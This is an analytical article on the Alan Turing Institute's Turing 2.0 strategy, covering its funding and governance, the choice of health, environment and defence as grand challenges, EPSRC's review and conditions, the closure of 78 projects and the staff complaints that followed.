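# The Alan Turing Institute's Turing 2.0 Strategy and Its Grand Challenges

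## The institute before 2023 and why it changed course

Turing 2.0 is the strategy that the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI), published in March 2023. Until then, the institute had spread its research over about a dozen programmes, from urban analytics to finance, an approach it calls Turing 1.0. Under the new strategy, it would concentrate on three broad social problems, or "grand challenges": health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. The institute's leaders wanted a change in large part because of who paid for Turing 1.0 and who could block its decisions.

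### Founding and growth

The idea for the institute came from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. In 2013 it recommended a national centre for data science, the use of statistics and computing to draw conclusions from large amounts of data. George Osborne, then Chancellor, allocated £42 million in the March 2014 budget to start one. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, ran a competition for university partners, which Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London won. The University of Cambridge reported in *Cambridge announced as one of five key partners* that the government money would last five years and that the universities would add their own. Computer Weekly reported that each university would contribute £5 million.

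The five universities and EPSRC signed a joint venture agreement in March 2015, and the institute began work that summer, with its headquarters in the British Library in London. Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering and safety charity, promised £10 million. In the same week GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, announced a research partnership with the institute on data analysis methods (GCHQ, 2015).

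The institute added AI to its original remit in 2017, after the Hall-Pesenti report to government on growing the British AI industry recommended it. Eight more universities joined in April 2018 on five-year agreements, and in 2022 the institute gave 25 others grants of up to £25,000 to build links with it. *Turing 2.0*, the institute's strategy document, counts 38 universities in the network, which appears to be the total of the founding universities and these two later groups. If so, about two-thirds of them belonged to the network through a grant too small to employ a researcher for a year.

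The institute also had eight "strategic partners", which typically signed up for about five years and several joint projects. Seven were Lloyd's Register Foundation, the consultancy Accenture, the drug company Roche, the Office for National Statistics, the air-traffic company NATS, the Gates Foundation and Singapore's defence research organisation, DSO. The eighth was the British defence and security community, which the institute counted as one partner although it comprised the Ministry of Defence, its laboratory Dstl, GCHQ and the security service MI5.

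### How Turing 1.0 worked

Research under Turing 1.0 was organised into programmes that the Alan Turing Institute described as "a mixture of shapes and sizes", loosely aligned to a set of broad challenges. The institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) lists fourteen programme directors under twelve headings. Some headings were fields of application, such as health and medical sciences, defence and security, and public policy. Two, "artificial intelligence" and "foundational AI", were about methods. "Tools, practices and systems" built things for other researchers to use. AI for science and government, which cut across several of the other programmes, involved more than 400 researchers and 200 partner organisations before it ended in 2022–23.

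Some of this work was very good. IceNet, which the institute developed with the British Antarctic Survey, forecasts Arctic sea ice six months ahead. Conventional forecasts simulate the physics of the ocean and atmosphere, which takes a lot of computing. IceNet's developers instead trained a neural network on satellite records to learn how ice and climate variables change together over space and time. An independent panel that reviewed the institute in 2023 noted in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) that IceNet was more accurate than traditional approaches and used one two-thousandth of the computing.

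Project Bluebird began at one of the institute's Data Study Groups, short events at which a mixed team of researchers works on a data problem brought by an outside organisation. NATS brought one, and the work grew into a full research partnership on air traffic control. The panel said Bluebird delivered the world's first AI system able to control a section of airspace in live trials.

The Turing Way is an online handbook, in progress since 2019, on how to do data science that other people can check and reuse. It exists because researchers often publish results without the data or code that produced them, so nobody outside the team can verify them. More than 400 people have contributed to the handbook, and readers have downloaded it over 17,000 times. The panel thought the handbook was excellent but was less sure how far its influence had spread, even inside the institute.

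Over five years the institute worked on several hundred projects. A climate model, a system for controllers and a manual of good practice have almost nothing in common except their host. A young institute in a new field could reasonably try many things to see which succeeded, and Bluebird is an example of this approach working. But nobody had settled what the institute as a whole was trying to achieve, so there was no obvious way to compare the three or decide which should get more funding.

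### Who paid

EPSRC, part of the national research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), was the institute's main funder throughout. It provides the institute's core funding, which is public money not tied to a particular project or partner, for running the organisation and for part of its research. The review panel put core funding at £15 million a year. This covered the executive, rent, legal and personnel staff, and computing, as well as part of the cost of events, programme management and a few of the research programmes.

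That was well under a third of the institute's income. The figures for the year to March 2023, from the Alan Turing Institute, break down like this:

| Source of income, 2022–23 | £ million |
|---|---|
| EPSRC, core operating costs | 10.0 |
| EPSRC, "ecosystem leadership" and the move to Turing 2.0 | 5.0 |
| EPSRC, for particular research | 13.7 |
| Other research councils | 2.1 |
| Founding and partner universities | 4.0 |
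| Strategic and other research partners | 10.6 |
| Trading and investment | 6.9 |
| Donations | 0.2 |
| Total | 52.5 |

The first two lines seem to be what the panel meant by core funding. The second also shows that EPSRC was paying for the move to Turing 2.0 before the institute had published a strategy of that name. EPSRC had given a one-off £10 million for the same purpose the year before. The institute's main funder was therefore backing a change of course by 2021–22 at the latest.

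EPSRC's first award had run for five years, but by the time of the review EPSRC had been granting core funding one year at a time for a couple of years, which the panel called "detrimental". An institute that does not know its budget beyond next March has to start a five-year programme without knowing whether its funding will be renewed. Total government grants also varied widely. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* records £19.0 million in the year to March 2021 and £35.0 million in the year after.

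In March 2023 the institute held £14.1 million in free reserves, above the £10.3 million its own policy required, and had set aside a further £9.9 million for work towards Turing 2.0. But it had no commitment of funding for later years until 2024, when UKRI agreed a five-year settlement.

Partners' money was tied to particular subjects, most clearly in defence. The institute dates its defence and security work to 2017, although its partnership with GCHQ began two years earlier. In June 2022 it opened the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which studies security policy. In January 2023 it opened a Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre, which Dstl funds, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). Defence therefore already had paying customers and its own research centres when the institute chose its grand challenges.

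### Who decided

The joint venture agreement gave the institute's six founders control of its board. Each appointed one trustee, and these trustees had to remain a majority however many independent members joined. In March 2023 the board had six founder trustees and five independent members. The founders had to agree unanimously on the chair, and they reserved certain matters for themselves. According to the review panel for EPSRC, the agreement also drew the board into operational decisions and gave every member a veto, which at times made decisions slow and difficult.

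This arrangement was fair in 2015, since the universities were contributing £25 million between them. By 2023 they no longer contributed core funding, and the panel found the arrangement hard to justify. Grants to the founders and other partner universities made up 40% of the institute's spending in 2021–22 and 24% the year after, so the bodies that appointed most of the trustees were also among the main recipients of its grants. EPSRC also had two roles, as chief funder and as a founder with a seat on the board.

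Suppose a chief executive in 2021 had wanted to close two programmes and spend the money on a third for five years. The core grant would have run out long before the five years ended. EPSRC and the partners had given much of the remaining money for named purposes, so closing a project would often have meant losing its income. Any trustee could also have blocked the plan, perhaps because their own university had staff in one of the programmes being closed. Under these rules, it was easiest to keep every programme and add new ones when someone offered to pay.

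UKRI's auditors, who examined the institute's governance alongside the review, gave it "moderate assurance", finding a good system with some room for improvement. The trustees had also recognised the difficulty with the founders' powers. During 2022–23 they reviewed the institute's constitution and proposed changes to support the new strategy, but these changes needed the founders' consent.

### The people in charge

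The strategy appeared under the name of Sir Adrian Smith, a statistician who had been director and chief executive since 2018 and was already due to leave. Doug Gurr had become chair of the board in July 2022, and the trustees approved the strategy within his first nine months. Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, stayed in his post as the institute began to carry out the strategy.

In July 2023 the institute named Jean Innes as its next chief executive. She would carry out a strategy that her predecessor and her chair had already settled. Innes had trained as a chemist and then worked at the Treasury, Amazon, the property website Rightmove and Faculty, a British AI company, according to the Bayes Centre's *The Alan Turing Institute appoints Jean Innes as new CEO* (2023).

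### The reasons given for changing

The Alan Turing Institute built its case for Turing 2.0 on the speed of AI. Data science and AI would keep developing in unpredictable ways over the next five years, it argued, and this would make it harder to bring together the people, ideas and data that a serious social problem requires. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier, and the strategy cites it as a sign of how widely language models were spreading. (Critics later charged that the institute had missed their rise.)

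It also argued that research was not reliably being put to use. A useful medical prediction tool, for example, needs statisticians, doctors, patient data, engineers to make the software reliable and a hospital willing to adopt it. A university department may have only the first two. The institute wanted to cover every stage from basic research to practical use, and it thought that its programmes had not linked the two closely enough.

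Scale was another reason for the change. The strategy argued that Britain had pockets of excellent research, but that these were rarely large enough to make a significant difference to national problems. It put private investment in AI worldwide at $93.5 billion in 2021. The institute spent £39.3 million in the year to March 2022, less than a thousandth of that, and divided it among a dozen programmes.

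The argument from size is the strongest of these because it leads directly to the remedy: an organisation with little money should do fewer things. The argument from speed is weaker, because if nobody can tell where AI is going, the institute has a reason to stay flexible, and it is not obvious why it should choose three subjects for five years. The institute partly conceded this, admitting that it had probably not made perfect choices and promising to keep watching for new areas.

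All of these reasons concern the state of the field or of British research in general. The strategy is almost wholly complimentary about Turing 1.0 itself, and does not base its case for change on the annual grants or the vetoes. The Alan Turing Institute was franker eighteen months later, under Innes, when its annual report of September 2024 conceded that the earlier focus had been "more diffuse", that work had sometimes sat in separate programmes with little contact between them, and that short-term core funding had held the institute back. This is closer to what the accounts and the review panel describe, though by then the institute had its five-year settlement and candour carried less risk.

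When the institute launched the strategy in March 2023, it had not yet secured that money. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute unveils strategy to support UK AI* presented the strategy as a way to help deliver the government's National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan from 2021, and the institute's own text makes the same connection at length. Smith wrote in his last annual report that he was confident EPSRC's five-year review would recognise the ambition of Turing 2.0. The review panel first met in May 2023.

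## What a grand challenge is and how the three were chosen

The strategy the panel came to review sorts research aims into three sizes. The largest are grand challenges, which the Alan Turing Institute compared to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They give an organisation a direction but are too broad to act on. The smallest are objectives, which a team can act on but which tend to achieve little unless they are connected to others. A mission sits in between and sets a clear target that can be reached only by pursuing a group of objectives together. It should be broad enough to interest the public and attract investment, but narrow enough for companies to take part and for success to be measurable.

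In defence, for instance, the grand challenge is to protect the UK, its people and the places they inhabit, which is too broad to plan work from directly. One possible mission beneath it is to defend critical national cyber-infrastructure autonomously, with software responding to attacks on vital networks without waiting for a human operator. Projects come below the mission, and the institute's AI for Cyber Defence research centre was already planning some that fit. Most AI in computer security classifies things, such as files as harmless or malicious. The centre wanted to use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Programs trained this way had beaten champions at complex video games, and defending a network is similar in that there is an opponent and the defender has only partial information. One project could test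 how far such a program can run and defend a network, and another could test whether it can find weaknesses in widely used applications.

Individual projects could be quite small. The institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* call (2024), which sought proposals on the related subject of the security of AI, offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project.

The missions in the strategy were only illustrations, and they lack the clear targets that the definition requires. The health example, "risk prediction and early diagnosis", and the environmental one, "quantifying biodiversity change and ecosystem health", only name topics. The British government had used the same vocabulary in its Industrial Strategy of 2017, and the missions it added a year later were more exact. Nesta's *Grand Challenges are so 2017. Bring on the missions* reported that one of them was for people to enjoy at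 least five extra healthy, independent years of life by 2035, a target that can be checked.

The institute's later missions were fuller but not much easier to check. The Engineer's *A national UK programme in AI and digital twins* lists four for environment and sustainability:

- automating the monitoring of biodiversity so that nature can recover
- making local environmental predictions to limit the effects of climate change
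- optimising infrastructure so that it uses natural resources sustainably
- modelling ways to achieve sustainable cities and regions in a net-zero world

A team could fail at the first two if its sensors miscounted species or its forecasts were no better than existing ones. It is harder to say what would count as failure in modelling ways to achieve sustainable cities.

In March 2023 the institute had not yet defined its grand challenges. It had picked three "areas of focus" and promised to work out the challenges and missions within each over the following months. The areas themselves soon became known as the grand challenges. The missions took longer. The institute recruited new directors for the challenges in early 2024, and DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that they would announce their missions later that year. Horton (2025), in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National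 Priorities*, described a programme with the same three areas, each with its own missions. The cyber example remained among the programme's aims, which included protecting energy, transport and utilities from cyber-attack, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks*.

### The three tests

The institute reasoned that other countries could spend far more than Britain, so it should concentrate on subjects that passed three tests:

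1. There is a significant social or economic challenge or opportunity.
2. Data science and AI could transform the subject.
3. The UK is in a position to build a lasting competitive advantage and lead the world, using unique assets, historical strengths or distinctive capabilities.

The first two tests exclude very little, since education, transport and energy would all easily pass them. The choice therefore has to depend mostly on the test of British advantage, which Computer Weekly took to mean subjects where the UK was already well placed.

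**Health.** The Alan Turing Institute pointed to an ageing population, more people with several illnesses at once and the rising cost of care. It argued that AI could help medicine move from treating disease to predicting it. Machine learning can use a patient's genome, retinal scans and readings from a wearable monitor to predict outcomes such as a heart attack or the onset of diabetes, but health systems had barely begun to use it systematically for this purpose.

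The institute based its case for a British advantage on four things: excellent medical researchers, a concentration of data scientists, large sets of patient records, and charities and drug companies able to fund work for years. Researchers can study the records inside secure computing systems, with patients' permission. This is a good case, but the records are an advantage only to the extent that researchers can get at them. A few paragraphs earlier, the institute had listed privacy worries and the difficulty of assembling coherent records over time among the reasons for slow progress.

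The environment and sustainability challenge addressed climate change and the risk of a sixth mass extinction, and the opportunity was the new industries that a green economy would need. The evidence that AI could transform the subject was early work on environmental forecasting and automatic species monitoring. For British advantage, the institute cited the expertise and data of the Met Office, the British Antarctic Survey, the Natural History Museum and the botanic gardens at Kew. Of the three challenges, this one probably fits that criterion best, because another country would struggle to copy decades of collections and observations. The institute could also point to IceNet, its own sea-ice forecasting system, as an example of what the data made possible.

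**Defence and national security.** The institute argued that defence is a government's first duty and that the government's 2021 defence review had stressed the risks and opportunities AI creates in cyber warfare and intelligence. On British advantage, it wrote that the UK needed a sovereign capability, meaning technology and skills it can use and control without depending on foreign suppliers, and that the national institute should therefore support it.

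That does not answer the question. A country needs to control its own defence technology whether or not it is good at making it, and has more reason to worry if it has fallen behind. The argument shows that defence is important, which the first test already covered, and it would apply equally well to France or Poland.

The institute could have argued that defence passed the tests by citing its work with the British defence agencies, which had attracted the US Department of Defense and Singapore's DSO. The strategy reports this interest on the same page as the tests, just above them. The interest is evidence that the institute had something distinctive to offer, though weaker evidence of a national lead. Defence may well deserve to pass, but the institute did not make the case. This matters more in hindsight, because the midterm review described in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of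 The Alan Turing Institute* (2026) recommended a single mission with resilience, security and defence at its core.

The strategy does not list rejected subjects or give scores. It does name financial services and manufacturing engineering as fields where Britain "has (or could build)" a leading position, which is nearly the wording of the advantage test, and says the institute will monitor them. Finance seems to pass that test more easily than defence, and the institute already had a finance programme, but it did not explain why it did not choose finance.

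Existing partnerships may have counted for as much as the tests. The strategy includes all eight of the institute's strategic partners. Roche is under health, and the British defence agencies and DSO are under defence. Lloyd's Register Foundation and NATS are under environment and sustainability, which the institute stretched to include engineering, energy and transport. Accenture, the Office for National Statistics and the Gates Foundation appear in a separate part on digital society. A selection based on the tests alone would probably have left out at least one partner. This doesn't prove that the institute chose the challenges to fit its contracts, and it had good reason to build on existing relationships.

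### The missing question

None of the tests covers additionality, meaning whether the institute would do work that a university or company could not or would not do alone. The test of British advantage can even favour subjects where the institute would add less. Health passes that test because Britain has strong medical research departments, wealthy charities and a national body for health data, any of which might do the work without the institute's help. A neglected subject with useful data and few researchers would do worse on the test but might offer a national institute more to do.

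The Alan Turing Institute argued in general terms that it could bring people together to deliver benefits that no single organisation could. But it applied the word "additionality" only to its work on digital society and policy, which it had not made a grand challenge. By its annual report of September 2024, the institute had recognised that it needed to ask "why Turing?" and to aim at complex problems that suited a national institute. Asking that question would have been more useful before it chose the subjects, eighteen months earlier.

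### What lay outside the three

Digital society and policy came closest to being a fourth challenge. The Alan Turing Institute planned to help government design public services, monitor the economy in real time, detect collusion in markets and make digital identity systems secure. Its strategy devoted two pages to the subject but did not apply the tests to it.

After a debate about whether the institute should do fundamental research at all, it decided to do so in support of the grand challenges. It concluded that the research councils were better placed to decide who did the rest. A group of research engineers would continue to build software and prepare data for the whole organisation. The institute also planned "research and innovation clusters" to bring in expertise that it and its partners lacked. The first cluster, on digital twins, started with £26 million. Digital twins are computer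 models that copy a physical system such as a heart or a city's roads.

Beyond research, the institute wanted to train people and inform public debate. It would run placements, fellowships and courses, including some for business leaders. It would write guidance on the ethics of AI, build shared tools for regulators and survey public attitudes. It would also keep working on technical standards through the AI Standards Hub, which it had set up in 2022 with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory.

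The strategy turned all this into 17 objectives, each with a list of "key results". The objectives are aims for the whole institute, so they are much larger than the objectives under a mission. Four concern research. The other 13 concern skills (six) and the public conversation (seven), even though the strategy's main promise was to do fewer things. Only Objective 1 is about launching and running the grand challenges.

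Few of the key results would show whether the institute had succeeded. Many commit it to "explore", "map" or "scope" something, which it could do without changing anything outside the institute. Hardly any contain a number, but one sets a minimum of three missions for each challenge, with funding and partners in place. That makes nine missions, or fewer if some served two challenges. Including digital society, fundamental research and the clusters, the total is about the same as the dozen programmes of Turing 1.0.

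If the missions had been precise, nine of them could have been a much more focused portfolio than twelve programmes. A mission with a real target eventually succeeds or fails, whereas a programme in urban analytics can continue indefinitely. The institute also promised ways to scale missions down and a check after five years on whether each challenge still mattered. But the three headings were broad enough to cover most of what the institute already did, and the strategy named no project that would stop.

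### The five-year review

The panel also noticed this. Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel, which had six other external members. Two were from Dstl, which paid for the institute's defence research centre. The others came from the London School of Economics, Oxford Brookes University, the Department for Transport and UK Quantum. Kedar Pandya of EPSRC advised the panel and also received its recommendations. Nothing in the report suggests that either link distorted the findings, but a panel with fewer ties to the institute's funders would have been easier to defend.

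The panel read the institute's documents and interviewed about 60 people, well over half of them staff, trustees, partners or others connected with the institute. At least four panel members had to attend each interview with someone connected with the institute, and at least two had to attend each of the others. The panel gave the institute draft findings in September 2023 and finished its report in December. EPSRC published the report in April 2024.

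The panel viewed the strategy favourably. It thought that the tighter focus would increase the institute's impact, and that the three challenges were right for the next five years. It also described additionality as central to Turing 2.0, which is surprising given the tests. The panel may have heard a better account in its interviews with the institute's leaders, who it said had explained the vision more clearly there than in the published document.

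The panel was much less happy about how the institute would carry out the strategy. It could not tell which new programmes the institute would start, or which Turing 1.0 activities it would end, change or give less priority. It doubted that staff understood the plan as well as the chief executive and chair did. It received no financial projections for the five years ahead.

Some interviewees could not see how the challenges would fit with the plans of other research funders. EPSRC funds engineering and physical sciences, but two of the three challenges were in health and the environment, which have their own research councils. The panel wanted UKRI and the government to agree on who should pay before the institute expanded much further into those subjects.

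The evidence on additionality was mixed. The panel judged that some work could not easily have happened elsewhere, such as the security policy centre and a laboratory run with the Royal Statistical Society that brought statisticians together to answer government questions about COVID-19. It did not think this was true of every programme. Some academics told the panel that the institute duplicated university research and competed with them for grants, though others disagreed. The panel wanted the institute to set out when to do research itself and when to help others do it.

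UKRI's auditors also found that staff had not filled in timesheets consistently, so the institute could not show that the salaries it charged to UKRI projects matched the hours people had worked on them. The auditors gave its handling of grants only "limited assurance".

### The conditions and the £100 million

The panel recommended another five years of core funding, at no less than £15 million a year, on four conditions:

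| Condition | What the institute had to produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A revised constitution, so that it could act for the whole UK and not under its founding universities' control | December 2024 |
| Clarity of strategy | A fuller account of each challenge, its expected results and its relation to continuing Turing 1.0 research | March 2024 |
| Implementation plan | A timetable, measures of success, and a list of activities to end, change or begin | March 2024 |
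| Financial plan | Expected income and spending for five years, in a form EPSRC could monitor | March 2024 |

The institute had to meet these conditions, or agree a clear timetable for meeting them, before EPSRC released more core funding. The implementation plan was the most important condition for Turing 2.0 because the institute would finally have to write down what it would stop doing.

Jean Innes, the new chief executive, welcomed the report and wrote that work on all four conditions was under way, but she did not say which activities would end. She singled out governance, where the institute had made the most progress. The founders had agreed a new constitution in February 2024, which the Alan Turing Institute described in its next annual report. Each founder could still nominate candidates for one seat, but the board would make the appointment. There had to be at least as many independent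 trustees as founders' nominees, and an independent chair would have the casting vote. This ended the old vetoes ten months before the deadline.

Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, announced £100 million for the institute in his March 2024 budget, and UKRI made the five-year award in April. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* tied the money to the three grand challenges, with fundamental research and a "fair digital society" in supporting roles. One of its two main examples of the institute's past success was guidance on how to explain decisions made by AI, which did not obviously fit any of the three challenges.

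The award was £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum. This was only £1.3 million more than EPSRC had given the institute in 2023–24, including grants for particular research. The main advantage of the award was that it ended the yearly grants.

The order of events is odd, however, because the panel had wanted a detailed strategy before the money. Pandya, replying for EPSRC, wrote that a plan of action was in place, but also that certainty of funding would let the institute develop focused programmes within its challenges, which puts the money first. The institute may have shown EPSRC unpublished plans, but it had the promise of £100 million before its new directors had announced their missions.

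The demand for a list of closures had the largest effect on the institute's staff, but coverage of the review mostly concerned other matters. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) led with the founders' control of the board, which the institute had already changed. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* emphasised the need for sustained funding and did not list the conditions. In its accounts to March 2025, the Alan Turing Institute (2025) cited EPSRC's conditions when explaining why it had reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them.

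## Which projects were closed, kept or merged, and what staff said

The institute took about two years to turn its promise to "do fewer things" into that list of 78. After publishing the strategy, it set up a transformation programme, which its executives ran and its trustees oversaw. The executives reviewed the research projects first, then began reviewing the operational teams.

In February 2024, as UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints directors to tackle societal issues* (2024) reported, the institute appointed four directors of science and innovation. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute hits ‘key milestone’ in AI strategy* gave their areas and backgrounds:

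- Marc Deisenroth of University College London, environment and sustainability
- Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, health
- Tim Watson of Loughborough University, defence and national security
- Andrew Duncan of Imperial College London, fundamental research

Outside the three grand challenges, fundamental research got a director but digital society and policy did not. Watson was the only one of the four directors who already led his subject at the institute, having run its defence and security programme since January 2022. By December 2025, he was also the only one the institute still listed among its scientific leaders.

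The institute has published little about its criteria for judging projects. Jean Innes, the chief executive, wrote in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* that the 78 projects "did not align with the new strategic direction", and that ending them did not reflect on their quality. The institute wanted a smaller set of projects that could offer unique capabilities, scale and impact. Innes gave no scores or thresholds and did not list the projects. This made the decisions hard to contest. Researchers can defend a project's quality by citing publications and users, but the people who wrote the strategy largely decide whether a project aligns with it.

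In the same report, Doug Gurr, the chair, came closer to a usable test when he wrote that the institute would work with partners who had deep knowledge of their field and "unique, secure or sensitive datasets". A university department would often struggle to get such data, so this at least partly answers the question of additionality. But he was describing the new portfolio after the decisions had been made, and it is not clear that anyone used this test to make them.

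### A quarter or three-quarters

The Financial Times reported the results of the project review in spring 2025. Fudzilla's *Turing Institute axes quarter of projects* (2025) relayed the full count:

| Decision | Projects |
|---|---|
| Closed | 21 |
| Completing | 49 |
| Transferred elsewhere | 4 |
| Undecided | 5 |
| Kept or adapted | 22 |
| Total | 101 |

A closed project is stopped early, while a completed one runs to its end and is not renewed. Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* reproduced a Financial Times passage saying that the institute would "shut or offload almost a quarter" of its projects. That share covers the 21 closures and four transfers, or 25 of 101 projects. Adding the 49 that were completing brings the total to 74, so nearly three-quarters of the projects were ending or leaving the institute.

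The institute lost somewhere between 25 and 74 projects because of Turing 2.0, and the number is probably well inside that range. Some of the 49 would have finished under any strategy, because research grants run out. Others would probably have led to a further grant or a successor project if the institute had still wanted that kind of work.

The figure of 78 became public in October 2025, when the institute announced its new programme and Horton reported that it had "closed, spun out or completed" that many projects. Those three categories correspond to 74 projects in the spring count. The institute most likely also ended four of the five projects it had been undecided about, which would leave 23. It may also have later dropped some of those it had meant to keep. Either way, most of the difference between the 21 closures in the spring count and the 78 is work that was finishing.

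In a parliamentary answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), Lord Vallance, a minister, traced the plan for fewer projects to the five-year review. The institute had settled the fate of 74 projects three months before Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, sent a letter in July 2025. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* also wrongly attributed the removal of the 78 projects to that letter. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK govs defence security and sovereignty AI* had made a similar connection in August.

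Each project counts as one in these figures, whether it was a small study or a large partnership, so they don't show how much money or staff time the institute moved. Its spending rose from £53 million to £58.1 million in the year of the review, while it was starting new projects alongside the old ones.

### What ended

The Guardian's *Staff at UK’s top AI institute complain to watchdog* (2025) named five pieces of work that the institute planned to close:

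- AI systems to detect online harms
- AI tools to help policymakers deal with inequality and affordability in housing
- measuring how major policy decisions, such as lockdowns, affect health inequality
- an AI-based analysis of how government and the media interact
- research on social bias in the results that AI produces

The institute was also pausing research towards a global approach to AI ethics and a study of how AI might affect human rights and democracy.

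Most of this work was about society and public policy, which the strategy had left outside the three challenges. The health inequality project was an exception, since it would seem to fit under health, but working on the subject of a grand challenge was evidently not enough to save a project. The health mission the institute chose focused on building computer models of individual patients' hearts, and a study of lockdowns did not fit it.

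The institute's plans for digital society changed more than its strategy had suggested. During 2024–25 the trustees received an external review of the digital society and policy programme. In July 2025 Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who had long directed a successful programme helping the public sector to use AI, left the institute. Two months later, its leaders allegedly told a staff meeting that digital society and policy did not interest ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). By December the institute was describing the subject as a "developing" function that would respond to demand, and a group that waits for government requests is unlikely to study subjects the government would rather avoid.

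### What stayed, and where it went

Much of the surviving research went into five missions, four under the grand challenges and one in fundamental research:

| Area | Mission | Work within it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and national security | Defending critical national infrastructure | Autonomous cyber defence, and benchmarks for cyber risk |
| Environment and sustainability | Environmental forecasting | IceNet (sea ice), FastNet and Aardvark (weather) |
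| Environment and sustainability | Sustainability | Marine operations, supply chains and infrastructure planning |
| Health | Cardiac digital twins | Virtual hearts for research and treatment |
| Fundamental research | AI for physical systems | AutoEmulate, which speeds up large simulations |

The case for merging projects is strongest in environmental forecasting. FastNet came from a partnership with the Met Office, and Aardvark from Cambridge researchers whom the institute supported. Both learn from data, as IceNet does, so the three teams face many of the same problems. Aardvark departs furthest from conventional forecasting, which has several stages, from processing observations to adjusting the result for a particular place. Aardvark does all of them in a single model. It uses readings from satellites, weather stations and balloons to forecast up to ten days ahead, and it runs in minutes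 on a desktop computer. The Alan Turing Institute said Aardvark's global forecasts were as accurate as those of the US weather service's main system, although Aardvark used only about a tenth of the available data.

One of the defence mission's tools, Smoke and Mirrors, imitates the control systems in a power grid or water station. Someone uploads a suspicious file, or the tool finds one itself, and any malware in it behaves as if it had reached a real target. The tool reports what the malware tried to do, so the real system's operators can quarantine the file and fix the weakness.

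The health team had automated the building of virtual hearts and applied the method to more than 55,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large medical research database. It had also worked with King's College London and Imperial College London on a more detailed set of over 3,800 hearts, which the researchers used to study how age, sex and obesity affect the heart's electrical properties.

The strategy had called for three missions per challenge, but defence and health had one each and environment had two. Biodiversity, the strategy's own example of an environmental mission, does not appear in the description of either environmental mission.

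Some work survived outside the missions. The partnership with Roche continued under health, and the three defence and security research centres stayed open. Project Bluebird, the air traffic control work with NATS, moved from environment and sustainability to defence. The institute now said it aimed to have a system control a section of airspace in live "shadow" trials alongside human controllers. The review panel had credited Bluebird with achieving something very similar two years earlier, which suggests the panel was too generous.

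The four transferred projects are harder to follow, since Innes did not name the organisations that took them on.

### The jobs

The institute had about 440 staff in spring 2025, when it was considering job cuts. It had given some of them notice of compulsory redundancy before the end of March, and set aside £0.2 million for the cost. By 10 August, according to The Guardian, it had told about 50 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce, that they were at risk of redundancy. In Britain, this warning opens a consultation, and not all of the 50 went on to lose their jobs.

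The figure also doesn't cover everyone the changes affected. BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported that in August the institute's leaders told staff that more people would be made redundant or would not have their contracts renewed. Researchers often work on contracts tied to a grant, so they can lose their jobs when a project is left to "complete" as well as when it is closed. According to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, Gurr expected the restructuring of the operational teams to finish that autumn, but the institute described it as still going on in its annual report, which the trustees approved in December.

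Senior people also left. Jonathan Atkins, the chief operating officer, left in July 2024. Jonathan Starck became chief technology officer that October and had left by May 2025. Margetts and Dorobantu left in July, and Innes announced her resignation in September.

### The letters of 2024

The earliest organised protest came in March 2024, when more than 180 people signed a letter to Innes, Atkins and Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, after the institute filled all four new director posts with men. Personnel Today's *Alan Turing Institute employees question commitment to diversity* reported that the leadership group mentioned in the letter had 13 men and six women, while the whole workforce was 47% female. The signatories asked how the institute encouraged applications from under-represented groups and how many women had been on the shortlists. They said they did not want to undermine the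 four men and looked forward to working with them.

Innes replied that the institute made appointments on merit through free and fair competition, and that she welcomed a discussion about what more it could do. She did not answer the question about shortlists, though an answer would have shown whether the problem lay in who applied or in who was chosen. The institute's scientific leadership did not become more gender-balanced. In December 2025 all six members of its science executive team were men, though women held half the places on the executive leadership team.

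In a separate letter in December 2024, 93 staff, about a fifth of the total, told the board that they had lost confidence in the leadership and warned that cost cuts were putting the institute's reputation at risk. People have since confused the two letters. *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations* (Faragher, 2025) described the letter with about 180 signatures as one of no confidence, although Personnel Today, which published the article, had described that letter correctly the year before. The mistake nearly doubles the number of staff said to have declared no confidence.

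Innes told the Financial Times that the transformation was significant and that "these processes are really unsettling", but that it was not about budget cuts. The institute had its £100 million award and expected to raise another £100 million from public and private sources. Innes's explanation is partly convincing. The institute ran deficits of £8.8 million and £9.2 million in the two years to March 2025, but it was largely spending money it had received or set aside earlier, and its general fund was in surplus. But it also forecast that the project review and the restructuring together would return it to an overall surplus, so it was counting on the savings even if they were not the reason for the changes.

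### The complaint to the Charity Commission

In August 2025 a group of staff complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reported that they gave a "well-founded fear of retaliation" as their reason for withholding their names. They made eight points. Among other things, they alleged that:

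- the trustees had failed to provide strategic direction or hold anyone to account
- the leadership had misused public money, making spending decisions without transparency or measurable results
- the trustees had not properly overseen senior appointments and departures
- the institute had a culture of "fear, exclusion, and defensiveness"
- the board had received the letter of no confidence and done nothing about it

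They also warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew its funding, as Kyle's letter had led them to fear.

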